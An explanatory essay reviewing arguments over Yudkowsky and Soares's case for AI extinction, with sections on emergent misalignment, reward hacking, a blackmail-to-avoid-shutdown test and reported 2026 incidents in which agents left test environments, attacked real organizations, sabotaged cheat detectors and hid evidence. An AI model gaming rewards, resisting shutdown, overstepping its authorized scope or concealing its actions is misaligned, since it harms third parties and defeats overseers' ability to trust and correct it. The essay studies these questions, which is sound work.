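Hanson is not persuaded by two proposed distinctions between AIs and human descendants. Some people told him that AI might change faster. He answers that cultural change is also fast, and that he sees no reason to care about time on the clock rather than the number of events the creatures live through. Others told him that human desires are less pliable than an AI's, but he thinks culture makes people quite pliable. In an exchange reported in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, he named family, gender, work and religion among the subjects on which values have already changed.

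A reply in the comments under Hanson's review compares minds to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't make a working engine, but a skilled engineer can still improve an engine by changing its design. Random changes to the blueprint will ruin it. On this view, people who love and understand their children can pass on what matters, and the danger comes from change that nobody directs.

That answer is incomplete, because few cultural changes were engineered either. A better answer is that children begin with human brains. Culture modifies their values from a starting point they share with their parents, whereas a language model's weights begin as random numbers. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think culture matters little compared with DNA, but they give it a large role. They credit Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and gave them equal standing,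 with helping to end most slavery, and they doubt that every path through history would have ended it. But they say that culture had these effects only because of how it interacted with the human brain, and that people therefore cannot simply raise an AI like a child.

The authors also don't want the future to belong to unchanged humans. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say there is no real conflict between caring about humans and caring about other minds. They object to a successor that values nothing worthwhile, even if it is very clever.

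Hanson disputes two premises, that training does not single out the intended goal and that very few of the possible goals leave room for people. He thinks that joy is probably common among minds, and that we can learn something about what an AI will later want from its past training. He also suspects that people could keep influencing AIs for a long time through reward and punishment. If he is right, the authors cannot conclude that the goals will be terrible just because they will be hard to predict. They would have to show that AIs will end up much further from human values than any human descendants would, and that nobody will be able to correct this. His objection does not show that they are wrong about how far AIs will end up from human values.

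### Learning from human writing

Natural selection could not have given early humans a desire to maximize their genetic fitness, because no brain contained the concept. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic at the time, points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that language models, by contrast, already have some grasp of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness from pre-training when developers start training them to be assistants. He accepts that a model could understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks motives are more likely to form around concepts that are present from early on.

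Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, her review for *Asterisk*, argues that the record so far doesn't look alien either. Chatbots flatter users because flattery keeps users talking, which is profitable. The book cites Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to break up a journalist's marriage and raged at him when it failed. Collier finds jealousy easy to understand, and notes that such open hostility had become very rare by the time ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. She also notes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion about alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand. If AIs would end up with alien values whether they were written or grown, she sees little point in a chapter on how companies grow them.

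Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, remembers the older argument differently. In his account, nobody in 2006 knew how to write down the right values or a procedure that would arrive at them, and growing an AI doesn't solve that problem. He also asks how Collier can know that Sydney was jealous. It produced the words of a jealous person, but he isn't sure it was an agent. He adds that hostility is not the only sign of failure, and mentions "Mecha Hitler", users who develop delusions, and coding models that quietly disable the tests they are supposed to pass.

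Harms is right that words are weak evidence of motives, but the same caution applies to the book. If Sydney's outbursts reveal nothing about what it wanted, they cannot show that it wanted something alien. Carlsmith makes a related complaint that people treat bad behavior in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behavior in such situations as evidence that it is easy. Most of the troubling cases he knows of involve goals that people can easily understand, such as finishing a task or protecting a value that the developers taught the model.

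Yudkowsky and Soares again answer with their imagined actress, who predicts how drunk people behave while staying sober herself. The analogy gives a reason not to trust the resemblance between a model's motives and human ones, but it doesn't show that the resemblance is false.

If models do acquire largely human motives from human text, training favors the intended goals much more than natural selection did, and the claim that friendly goals are very rare among those that fit the training examples is also weaker. The AI's goals could still be a distorted version of something people value. Yudkowsky once worried about AIs that would care about love and happiness but leave out music and freedom. According to Harms, he no longer expects AIs to come even that close to human values. He expects parts of an AI's goal to be roughly right on the training examples but to lead to very different results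 when the AI pursues them as far as it can.

### Developers can adjust as they go

Natural selection had no foresight, whereas developers can test a model, find faults and retrain it. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger who reviewed the book, gives a 70% chance that ordinary training alone will avoid catastrophic misalignment. He argues that evolution did nothing to prepare people for birth control, but developers can train AIs to be friendly in many different settings. He also argues that evolution selected for fitness without selecting for creatures that believed fitness was what mattered.

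Dogs are an encouraging case. The critic who prefers the breeding analogy notes that dogs respond to human faces with oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and have smaller adrenal glands and lower baseline stress hormone levels than wolves. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and those that do are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression. But selection has side effects, and breeding pugs for flat faces also made it hard for them to breathe. The critic also admits that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might replace humanity with better owners who never tire of playing with it.

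Harms agrees that having an intelligent designer who can check, anticipate and adapt is an important advantage. He doubts that the companies use it well, and he thinks foresight would have limits even if they did. He imagines, for example, a person who has become a digital being and edited their own mind to want only to work as an accountant and pile up money. Practically nothing in any model's training shows how to treat such a being, just as nothing in the lives of early humans prepared them for condoms. A superintelligence would face many inventions that its developers never thought of.

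Harms also denies that training selects directly for good motives. It rewards behavior, as natural selection did, and he lists habits that might play the role in a model that sexual desire plays in humans: being polite, solving mathematical problems, getting users to press the like button, and ending a reply with a question. Each accompanies good service in training but would make a poor ultimate goal. Raters can also introduce errors. Harms writes that if slaveholders had rated the answers, the AI would have learned to argue for slavery. He later accepted that Bentham's Bulldog may have meant all ordinary alignment methods, not only human ratings, in which case part of his reply does not address Bentham's Bulldog's argument.

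This objection challenges the premise that training does not single out the intended goal. It also partly challenges the premise about new options, since developers can train for options they foresee. It greatly weakens the evolutionary comparison. The worry about situations that nobody foresaw or could rehearse remains, and it grows with the AI's abilities.

### Could refusing bad actions be enough?

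Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AIs trained by present methods will have strange motives, but he disagrees mainly about what follows from that. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a world shaped by extreme optimization for slightly wrong goals would be roughly worthless to people. An AI that ran the world in pursuit of its favorite future would therefore need almost perfect values. But he doesn't think anyone should try to build that AI, which Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign". Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power. Yudkowsky calls an AI *corrigible* if its values are imperfect but it somehow leaves people alive and in control.

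The difference is whether a motive concerns outcomes or actions. An AI that wanted to minimize lying in the world might tell one lie now to prevent five later. A person with a rule against lying would refuse to tell the first lie, even if refusing means they will tell five later. Carlsmith wants an AI's attitude to seizing power to work like that rule, removing certain options before the AI chooses among the rest.

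A filter can be slightly wrong and still work. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a strange concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if it could seize power in a situation where schmonesty permits doing so and honesty doesn't. As a precedent, he cites image recognition programs that identify cats. They make mistakes that no person would make, so their concept of a cat is somewhat alien, yet they can still recognize cats in new kinds of photograph. Producing the most catlike image possible would be a much harsher test of that concept.

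Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many strange preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that an AI would attempt a takeover only if its desire for more outweighed its aversion to the necessary actions and to the risk of failure. He thinks the authors assume a machine so powerful that taking over has almost no downside for it.

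Carlsmith doesn't think refusal is easy to secure. Companies will want AIs that can do things like make money over ten years without breaking the law, and every restriction gets in the way of the AI's task. An AI that won't lie may try to gain power without technically lying. A weak aversion to breaking a rule would give way under pressure, while an absolute one could leave the AI obsessed with the tiniest chance of breaking it. The AI might also build a successor that doesn't share its scruples. Carlsmith notes that all these problems would arise even in an AI with perfectly human concepts, so they don't support the book's argument from alien motives in particular.

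Carlsmith criticizes the last premise and the step from there to catastrophe. An AI with alien goals could still leave room for people if it reliably refused certain actions. The authors would have to show that a small error in an AI's reasons for refusing usually leads it to try to seize power, and Carlsmith has seen no developed argument for that. Collier made a similar complaint in reply to Harms. She would accept that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but the book sets out to show that everyone will die. Harms, who shares much of the authors' pessimism, calls the book an introductory text and thinks a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as the authors has made a mistake. He says the authors' confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding any.

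The authors' best answer is that a superintelligence would face a much larger change than a cat program dealing with unfamiliar photographs. It would have to keep turning down power while its abilities and choices grew far beyond anything in its training. Carlsmith thinks developers could reduce the jump by raising an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to seize power, then training and testing it again at the new level. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work, so that it could not tell which tasks were checked. These measures are most promising for AIs of intermediate ability, and he wants to use such AIs to find a better way of building the stronger ones. He thinks a superintelligence with strange, poorly understood drives might keep turning down power, but he shares the authors' alarm at the idea of having to rely on that.

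## What experiments and incidents show about present alignment methods

Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, but researchers can use existing models to test Yudkowsky and Soares's claims about training. If training instills something other than what developers intend, small changes to training should have effects that nobody planned, and good behavior should often fail to carry over to situations unlike the training examples. Researchers have measured both since 2025. In 2026 some models also broke into real organizations' computer systems, which provided less controlled evidence.

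### Bad examples in one field

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way could make it misbehave in unrelated ways. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. Then they asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to eight questions they had selected were misaligned. It wrote that AIs should enslave people, praised Nazis, and recommended dangerous activities to a user who complained of boredom. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The retrained model's rate was lower on a wider set of questions.

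Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the user's message explained that it was for a computer security class. What the model learned therefore depended less on the code than on what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it. In the training data for another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a certain phrase. The trained model then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so someone testing the model without it would have found little wrong.

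Other groups soon reproduced the effect, which Betley and colleagues called *emergent misalignment*. Training on harmful medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous extreme-sports tips produced it, even in a model with only half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI traced it largely to the "toxic persona" pattern inside GPT-4o. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore the model's normal behavior.

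These experiments support the claim that developers don't choose what a model learns, because nobody would expect examples of bad code to produce a model that praises Nazis. They fit the claim about alien goals much less well. The model acted like a stock villain, a character common in the human writing it was trained on, apparently because bad traits are connected inside it. If good traits are connected in the same way, developers may not need to teach each one separately. Yudkowsky wrote on X at the time that he would not have predicted the result and that, for roughly this reason, it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far.

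### Learning to cheat

Betley and colleagues put the bad examples into the training data themselves. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a model can also pick up bad traits from badly designed rewards. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task.

Researchers trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then on real tasks from Claude's training that they knew allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its results worsened on every misalignment test the researchers were running. Without being trained to do either, it tried to sabotage code for detecting cheats in 12% of the attempts when asked to work on it, and reasoned about how to hide harmful aims in about half of its answers to questions about its goals.

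After ordinary safety training, which was based on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks worked better. It still cheated almost every time, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Permission had changed what cheating implied about the character doing it, as the security class had done for insecure code.

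Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger version of the experiment. Researchers took a model of the Opus class, one of the company's most capable, and trained it on 80 real tasks in which models either had cheated or could have. They then put it into simulated cybersecurity scenarios, with another language model generating the computer systems' responses. The trained model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on biological weapons if a grader wanted it. In the same cybersecurity scenarios, neither the model before this extra training nor several publicly available Claude models misbehaved to the same degree.

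The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is good evidence that the cheating tasks caused the change. If so, developers can look for this fault and remove it. Anthropic has tried to do this, but its account shows that such faults are common in real training. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of them, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Sometimes a human reviewer had dismissed a correct warning from an automated monitor.

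Two months earlier, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by piling caveats onto its answers. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, since a reward for honesty had strengthened a habit that only looked like honesty to the grader. But Anthropic noticed the habit, went back to a version of the model without it, and changed the tasks, a kind of correction that did not occur in natural selection when people began to prefer sucralose.

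### Teaching a model why

Besides removing bad lessons, developers want good lessons to hold in situations that training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of achieving this. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, older models whose training text was written before the researchers published their test, so neither could have read about it.

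The test puts a model into fictional dilemmas. In one, the model is an agent with access to a company's email, and it learns that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It can blackmail him or accept the shutdown. Others offer a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Without further training, Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma.

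| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI declines the unethical option | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

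Showing the model the right choice in nearly identical situations therefore helped surprisingly little. Examples that included reasons did far better. The advice conversations matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, although in them the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the rate rose from about 1% to 19%.

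They also used an automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehavior, to check whether the improvement extended beyond the three dilemmas. The model trained on advice did best overall. Training directly on dilemmas like the test ones did not reduce misbehavior in the audit. Anthropic had used that kind of training on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained after changing its methods, so the blackmail figure alone would have made Sonnet 4.5 seem much safer than it was.

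The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. These texts contained no dialogue with a user and were not written around blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through further training by trial and error, which could have eroded them.

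Kutasov and colleagues offer a fairly reassuring explanation for the original misbehavior. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with few examples of an agent using tools. They think that when the model faced a dilemma as an agent, it read the instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to. As they expected, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the blackmail came from science fiction and a gap in the training rather than from an alien purpose that the training had failed to change.

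However, the model had not fully adopted the new character. It answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what "you" believe, and they found the same gap in Opus 4.5. They also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. This matters because companies are rapidly adding training that rewards results.

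Lindsey was more pessimistic in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of *Teaching Claude Why*, for which Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data, several of which failed in the way Lindsey describes. They found the best ones by trial and error and say they don't fully understand why those work. So developers can influence a model's character more than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but they can't yet predict which training will have a lasting and general effect.

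### The break-ins of 2026

Experiments like these usually take place in simulations, where a model can do no harm. But on July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could find weaknesses in software. Derek Thompson (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, in which they discussed how to succeed at their tasks, cheat on them, work together, and erase the evidence. Gioino writes that in many cases the agents tried to hide what they had done.

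The incident gave Soares hope because of its effect on the public, though the break-in itself did nothing to make AI safer. A lay reader can follow a story about agents conspiring to cheat much more easily than an argument about gradient descent. The story became public only because the agents left a readable record, which a more capable group might not do, and because OpenAI published what it had found.

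OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. In the tests, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

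Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. In every run it eventually recognized that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, one of them belonging to a security company. It had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. Then it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
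- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, realized later that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped without being told to.

Anthropic saw no sign of "a model pursuing a goal of its own" in any of the runs. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a *harness* is the software that connects a model to its tools. A month later, it still blamed poor security but also listed two faults in the models themselves. They had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions about whether the targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

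By then the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had published an incident of its own. It too had set Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, but had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. That rate, 21%, is not comparable with the roughly one run in 23,500 in Anthropic's review, which covered many different tests and models and consisted mostly of runs that gave Claude little opportunity to attack anything real. The UK figure is the better guide to what Mythos 5 does when it has a difficult hacking task and an open internet connection, although with only 43 runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

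Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth break-in, which the company's first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried it out in January 2026. After finding it, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the four known cases and no others as serious. Almost all of this evidence comes from the company whose models misbehaved, though it has arranged to share transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator.

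Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further, milder cases in which Claude ran commands on a server without permission, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the police marked it as spam. Anthropic rates these actions as much less severe than the break-ins, with minimal effects. They are still informative because some happened during ordinary internal use, when no one had asked the model to attack anything.

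In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called the newly launched Astra "our most aligned model yet". Reuters then reported on September 28, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

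### A predicted gap or ordinary faults

A good deal of this evidence fits what Yudkowsky and Soares predicted, and these problems arose without anyone needing to want a dishonest or reckless AI. Training that rewarded results produced agents that kept going when they should have stopped, and rewarding honesty produced caveats. Better scores on a familiar test did not mean better behavior elsewhere, and one company followed its most aligned model with one it wouldn't release.

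But the incidents are stronger evidence of unwanted goals than of alien ones. The agents were trying to succeed at the exercises their makers had set, by means their makers would have forbidden. Any student who has cheated in an exam and covered it up would understand the motive. A critic such as Carlsmith can therefore accept all these cases and still deny that models are acquiring goals that make no sense to people.

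The cases are more awkward for Carlsmith's own proposal, in which an AI with imperfect goals stays safe because it reliably refuses certain actions. Mythos 5 had something like the right aversion. It recognized that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then found a reason to think the rule didn't apply. Such an aversion gives little protection if the model can talk itself out of believing the facts that trigger it. Opus 4.7 continued even after recognizing that the company was real. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise anyway.

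The companies see faults they can trace and reduce. Only the newest of the three Claude models stopped in the July incidents, though Anthropic warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison. The experiment with 80 flawed tasks links one kind of misbehavior to a cause developers can remove. Anthropic also thinks the design of the tests contributed to the incidents. Telling a model it has no internet access when it does gives it a reason to doubt that anything it finds online is real. The company now advises testers to state what a model may not do and to watch each run live.

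AI may also speed up the repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten known faults, including deception and flattery, out of other models. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, measured the result and tried again. The best methods greatly reduced the faults while largely preserving the models' abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse, and starting the agents off with the humans' ideas didn't help.

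This is impressive progress on faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues chose these ten because public benchmarks exist for them, so an objective score can show whether a repair has worked without relying on fallible human judgment. Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about faults that have no such score. An automated researcher might make those faults harder to notice if it learned to produce whatever its human supervisors found convincing.

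Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, rejects the whole subject of extinction. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he calls it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, realize that people are exploiting them, and rise up. He compares a chatbot to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He takes agents more seriously, and wants public debate to focus on near and obvious dangers, such as cybersecurity and companies' liability for what their products do.

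Kaplan's priorities suit the incidents of 2026 well. Real organizations suffered break-ins, and someone has to be responsible for them whether or not the models involved were a step toward anything worse. But the revolt in the book, unlike the one he dismisses, requires neither resentment nor consciousness. The Hugging Face agents did not need either to leave their test environment and discuss how to hide the evidence. To answer the book, Kaplan would have to explain why more capable agents with the same behavior would remain only a security problem.

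An engineering fault can still do harm, and the authors would themselves describe the loss of human control as the result of one. They disagree with the companies about whether developers will keep finding the faults in time, and the record so far is mixed. OpenAI caught the problems with GPT-6.1 before release. Anthropic discovered its January break-in about seven months late, and of the three organizations in its July report, the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

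### From present models to a superintelligence

Better tests would not fully settle the matter. Suppose a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a failure rate above about 3 in 10,000 would be unlikely in situations like those tested, but the calculation gives no information about other situations.

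A real opportunity to seize power is necessarily one of those. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers can't test an AI on them, because a failure could kill the people running the test. Carlsmith wants developers to make sure that an AI follows instructions on safe inputs, rule out that it is only pretending, and study how its behavior carries over from one safe input to another until they can justifiably predict what it will do on a dangerous one. Experiments like those in *Teaching Claude Why* are an early part of that study, and Lindsey's remark about poor generalization suggests that much of it remains to be done.

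Greater intelligence could make matters better or worse. Mythos 5 did harm partly because it misjudged where it was, and a superintelligence would be much less likely to mistake the internet for a simulation. A superintelligence that cared about not harming people would therefore stop sooner, but one that didn't care would also know when it was being tested and could behave perfectly in the tests. Both would look better than Mythos 5 in the kind of tests developers run today, so developers could not use improving results to tell them apart.

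The bad results may not transfer to a superintelligence either. If blackmail came from a lack of training examples with tools, and sabotage came from tasks that rewarded cheating, then better data could remove both long before anyone builds one. The 2026 incidents involved models under unusual conditions, with some of their normal safeguards switched off and instructions to attack something. These incidents show that present methods leave dangerous gaps, but not that every future method will. The authors' claim that everyone would die requires gaps that persist until superintelligence.

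Kutasov and colleagues, who reported some of the most encouraging results, write that aligning a superintelligence is an unsolved problem. They have no systematic evidence about how their methods will work on much more capable models. They also point out that models aren't yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic.

Evan Hubinger, one of their co-authors, thinks well of existing models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considered whether he would rather trust the values Claude 3 Opus would hold after long, well-informed reflection or those a typical human would. He found it a close call and said he would probably pick Claude. But he has also put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. As Derek Thompson quotes him, he fears a superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, and he has never been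 able to test such a system.

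## Why the authors think a mistake could not be corrected

Engineers usually solve hard problems through trial and error. Early submarines often flooded, crashed or exploded, and their builders learned from the wrecks. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't learn about superintelligence this way, because developers can safely test their methods only on AIs that are too weak to take over, and those methods must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough. If developers could learn from their failures, the difficulty of alignment would be a reason to expect accidents and delays rather than extinction.

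### Before and After

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future at the point where an AI, or a group of AIs, becomes able to kill everyone. They call the two periods Before and After. Developers have to align an AI Before, and the alignment has to hold After. A separate deadline is the point at which an AI can resist its developers' attempts to align it, which might come sooner. In the authors' account, four things change:

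| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's options | It sees no realistic way to take over | It sees a real one and understands it in detail |
| The AI's mind | Developers can study it | It has become more capable, or has built successors that work differently inside |
| Staged tests | Testers can fool it with a fake opportunity | It can tell a fake opportunity from a real one |
| A failure | Developers retrain the model and try again | Nobody is left to try again |

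They illustrate the change in options with an imagined person who wants to make a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. This person first tries Bob out as the mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and could still beat him up and refuse him the job. He has no army to send against parliament, so nobody learns whether he would send one.

Developers might trick an AI into believing that it could take over, and train it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this would work only on an AI gullible enough to believe in weapons that don't exist. A later AI that had designed a real weapon or escape route would be in a different situation from the one used in training. Developers might also learn to read an AI's thoughts and reproduce in the laboratory the state of mind of an AI that sees a real opportunity to take over. They would then depend on a theory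 of how minds change as they become more capable, and that theory would get its first real test only once an AI could actually take over.

The authors don't think even a large amount of evidence from Before would settle the matter. In another of their stories, aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newtonian mechanics, which makes superb predictions but goes wrong near the speed of light. One of the few warnings is the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. A regulator would have to stop the mission because of that tiny discrepancy. The story shows that a successful theory can fail in new conditions, but not how often this happens. Newtonian mechanics has also worked in new conditions, such as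 when it was used to send a spacecraft to Neptune, far beyond any planet Newton knew.

Some people hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. Yudkowsky and Soares think this has the same weakness, because developers could test the arrangement only with AIs too weak to overthrow it. More optimistic writers also recognize this problem. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares research on today's AIs to studying human medicine using only mice, and preparing for far more capable AIs to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials.

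### Space probes, reactors and computer security

In the chapter "A Cursed Problem", Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to three kinds of engineering. These comparisons are central to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review published by the law and security site Lawfare.

Defects in space probes often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach the probe to repair it. Engineers can test it on Earth, but not in the place where it has to work. AI is a harder case for two reasons. Losing a probe costs money, but its builders can use what they learn on the next one, whereas the authors think a failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody to try again. Probe engineers also start with precise theories of orbits, heat and radiation. The authors accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, and credit that kind of understanding, which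 they think AI research lacks. However, developers can watch and retrain an AI after release, as long as the AI does not prevent this.

Nuclear reactors are dangerous because the reaction feeds on itself, with each splitting atom releasing neutrons that split others. If every generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the one before, *n* generations multiply the reaction by *kⁿ*. A generation can last about a ten-thousandth of a second, so if all the neutrons came out at once, *k* = 1.001 would multiply the reaction about 22,000 times in one second. Reactors are controllable because roughly 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium emerge seconds later, which slows the growth at the same *k* to around 1% a second. Once *k* passes about 1.0065, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and it grows too fast for anyone to react.

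Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a fairly small change in an AI could have a similarly abrupt effect. Physicists knew about the late neutrons before they built the first reactor, but nobody knows whether AI development has such a threshold or where it would be. Unlike the comparison with space probes, this one also assumes that improvements in AI would build on one another very quickly.

In computer security, a defender has to close every hole because an attacker needs only one. If a guard has a 99% chance of stopping each independent attempt, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds. For a superintelligence, the attacker could be the AI that the guard is supposed to contain. This calculation assumes that the attacker can keep trying after it fails. If developers shut an AI down for good the first time they caught it, it would get only one attempt. In *If someone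 builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer for the magazine The Argument doubts that people would follow even a brilliant containment plan, since they already run AI-written code on their own computers without supervision.

In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope disputes the security comparison. He points out that most fields, including raising children, manage without a security expert's suspicion, and he considers raising children a better analogy for training a model. A model in training isn't trying to defeat its makers. The comparison assumes an AI that already wants to escape, so it supports the claim that containment can't replace alignment but gives little reason to think alignment itself will fail.

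Kraus thinks all such analogies risk misleading people about a technology without a clear precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some comparisons make alignment look easier, but reply that nuclear weapons, unlike a superintelligence, can't copy or improve themselves or outsmart humanity. Kraus answers that nuclear weapons developed from explosives, which were already lethal, whereas AI has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. His answer, written in December 2025, became weaker in 2026, when AI agents broke into real organizations' systems.

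### Having AI do the research

AI companies' main plan for alignment is to get help from AI. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, which gives an early summary of the plan, says developers would train AI with human feedback for as long as that works, then have AIs help them supervise more capable AIs, and finally use AIs that are at least minimally aligned to do alignment research. The writer considers this the closest thing to a plausible plan and finds it embarrassing that nobody has a better one.

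Some of the book's critics have developed the idea further, including Joshua Clymer in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (joshc, 2025). Clymer thinks an AI takeover is plausible but far from certain. He would start with agents that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that take a human expert 12 months and that people can still check. Those agents would build an AI that follows instructions on 24-month tasks. That AI would build one that people could also trust with work in other fields, such as diplomacy. Each generation would have to align only a slightly more capable successor.

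Weaker AIs could supervise a stronger one in several ways. Many 12-month agents could grade a single 24-month agent. They could train it on hard forecasting questions about past events while withholding the answers. They could also work very fast, since 10,000 copies of a researcher, each thinking at ten times human speed, would do 100,000 years of work in a year.

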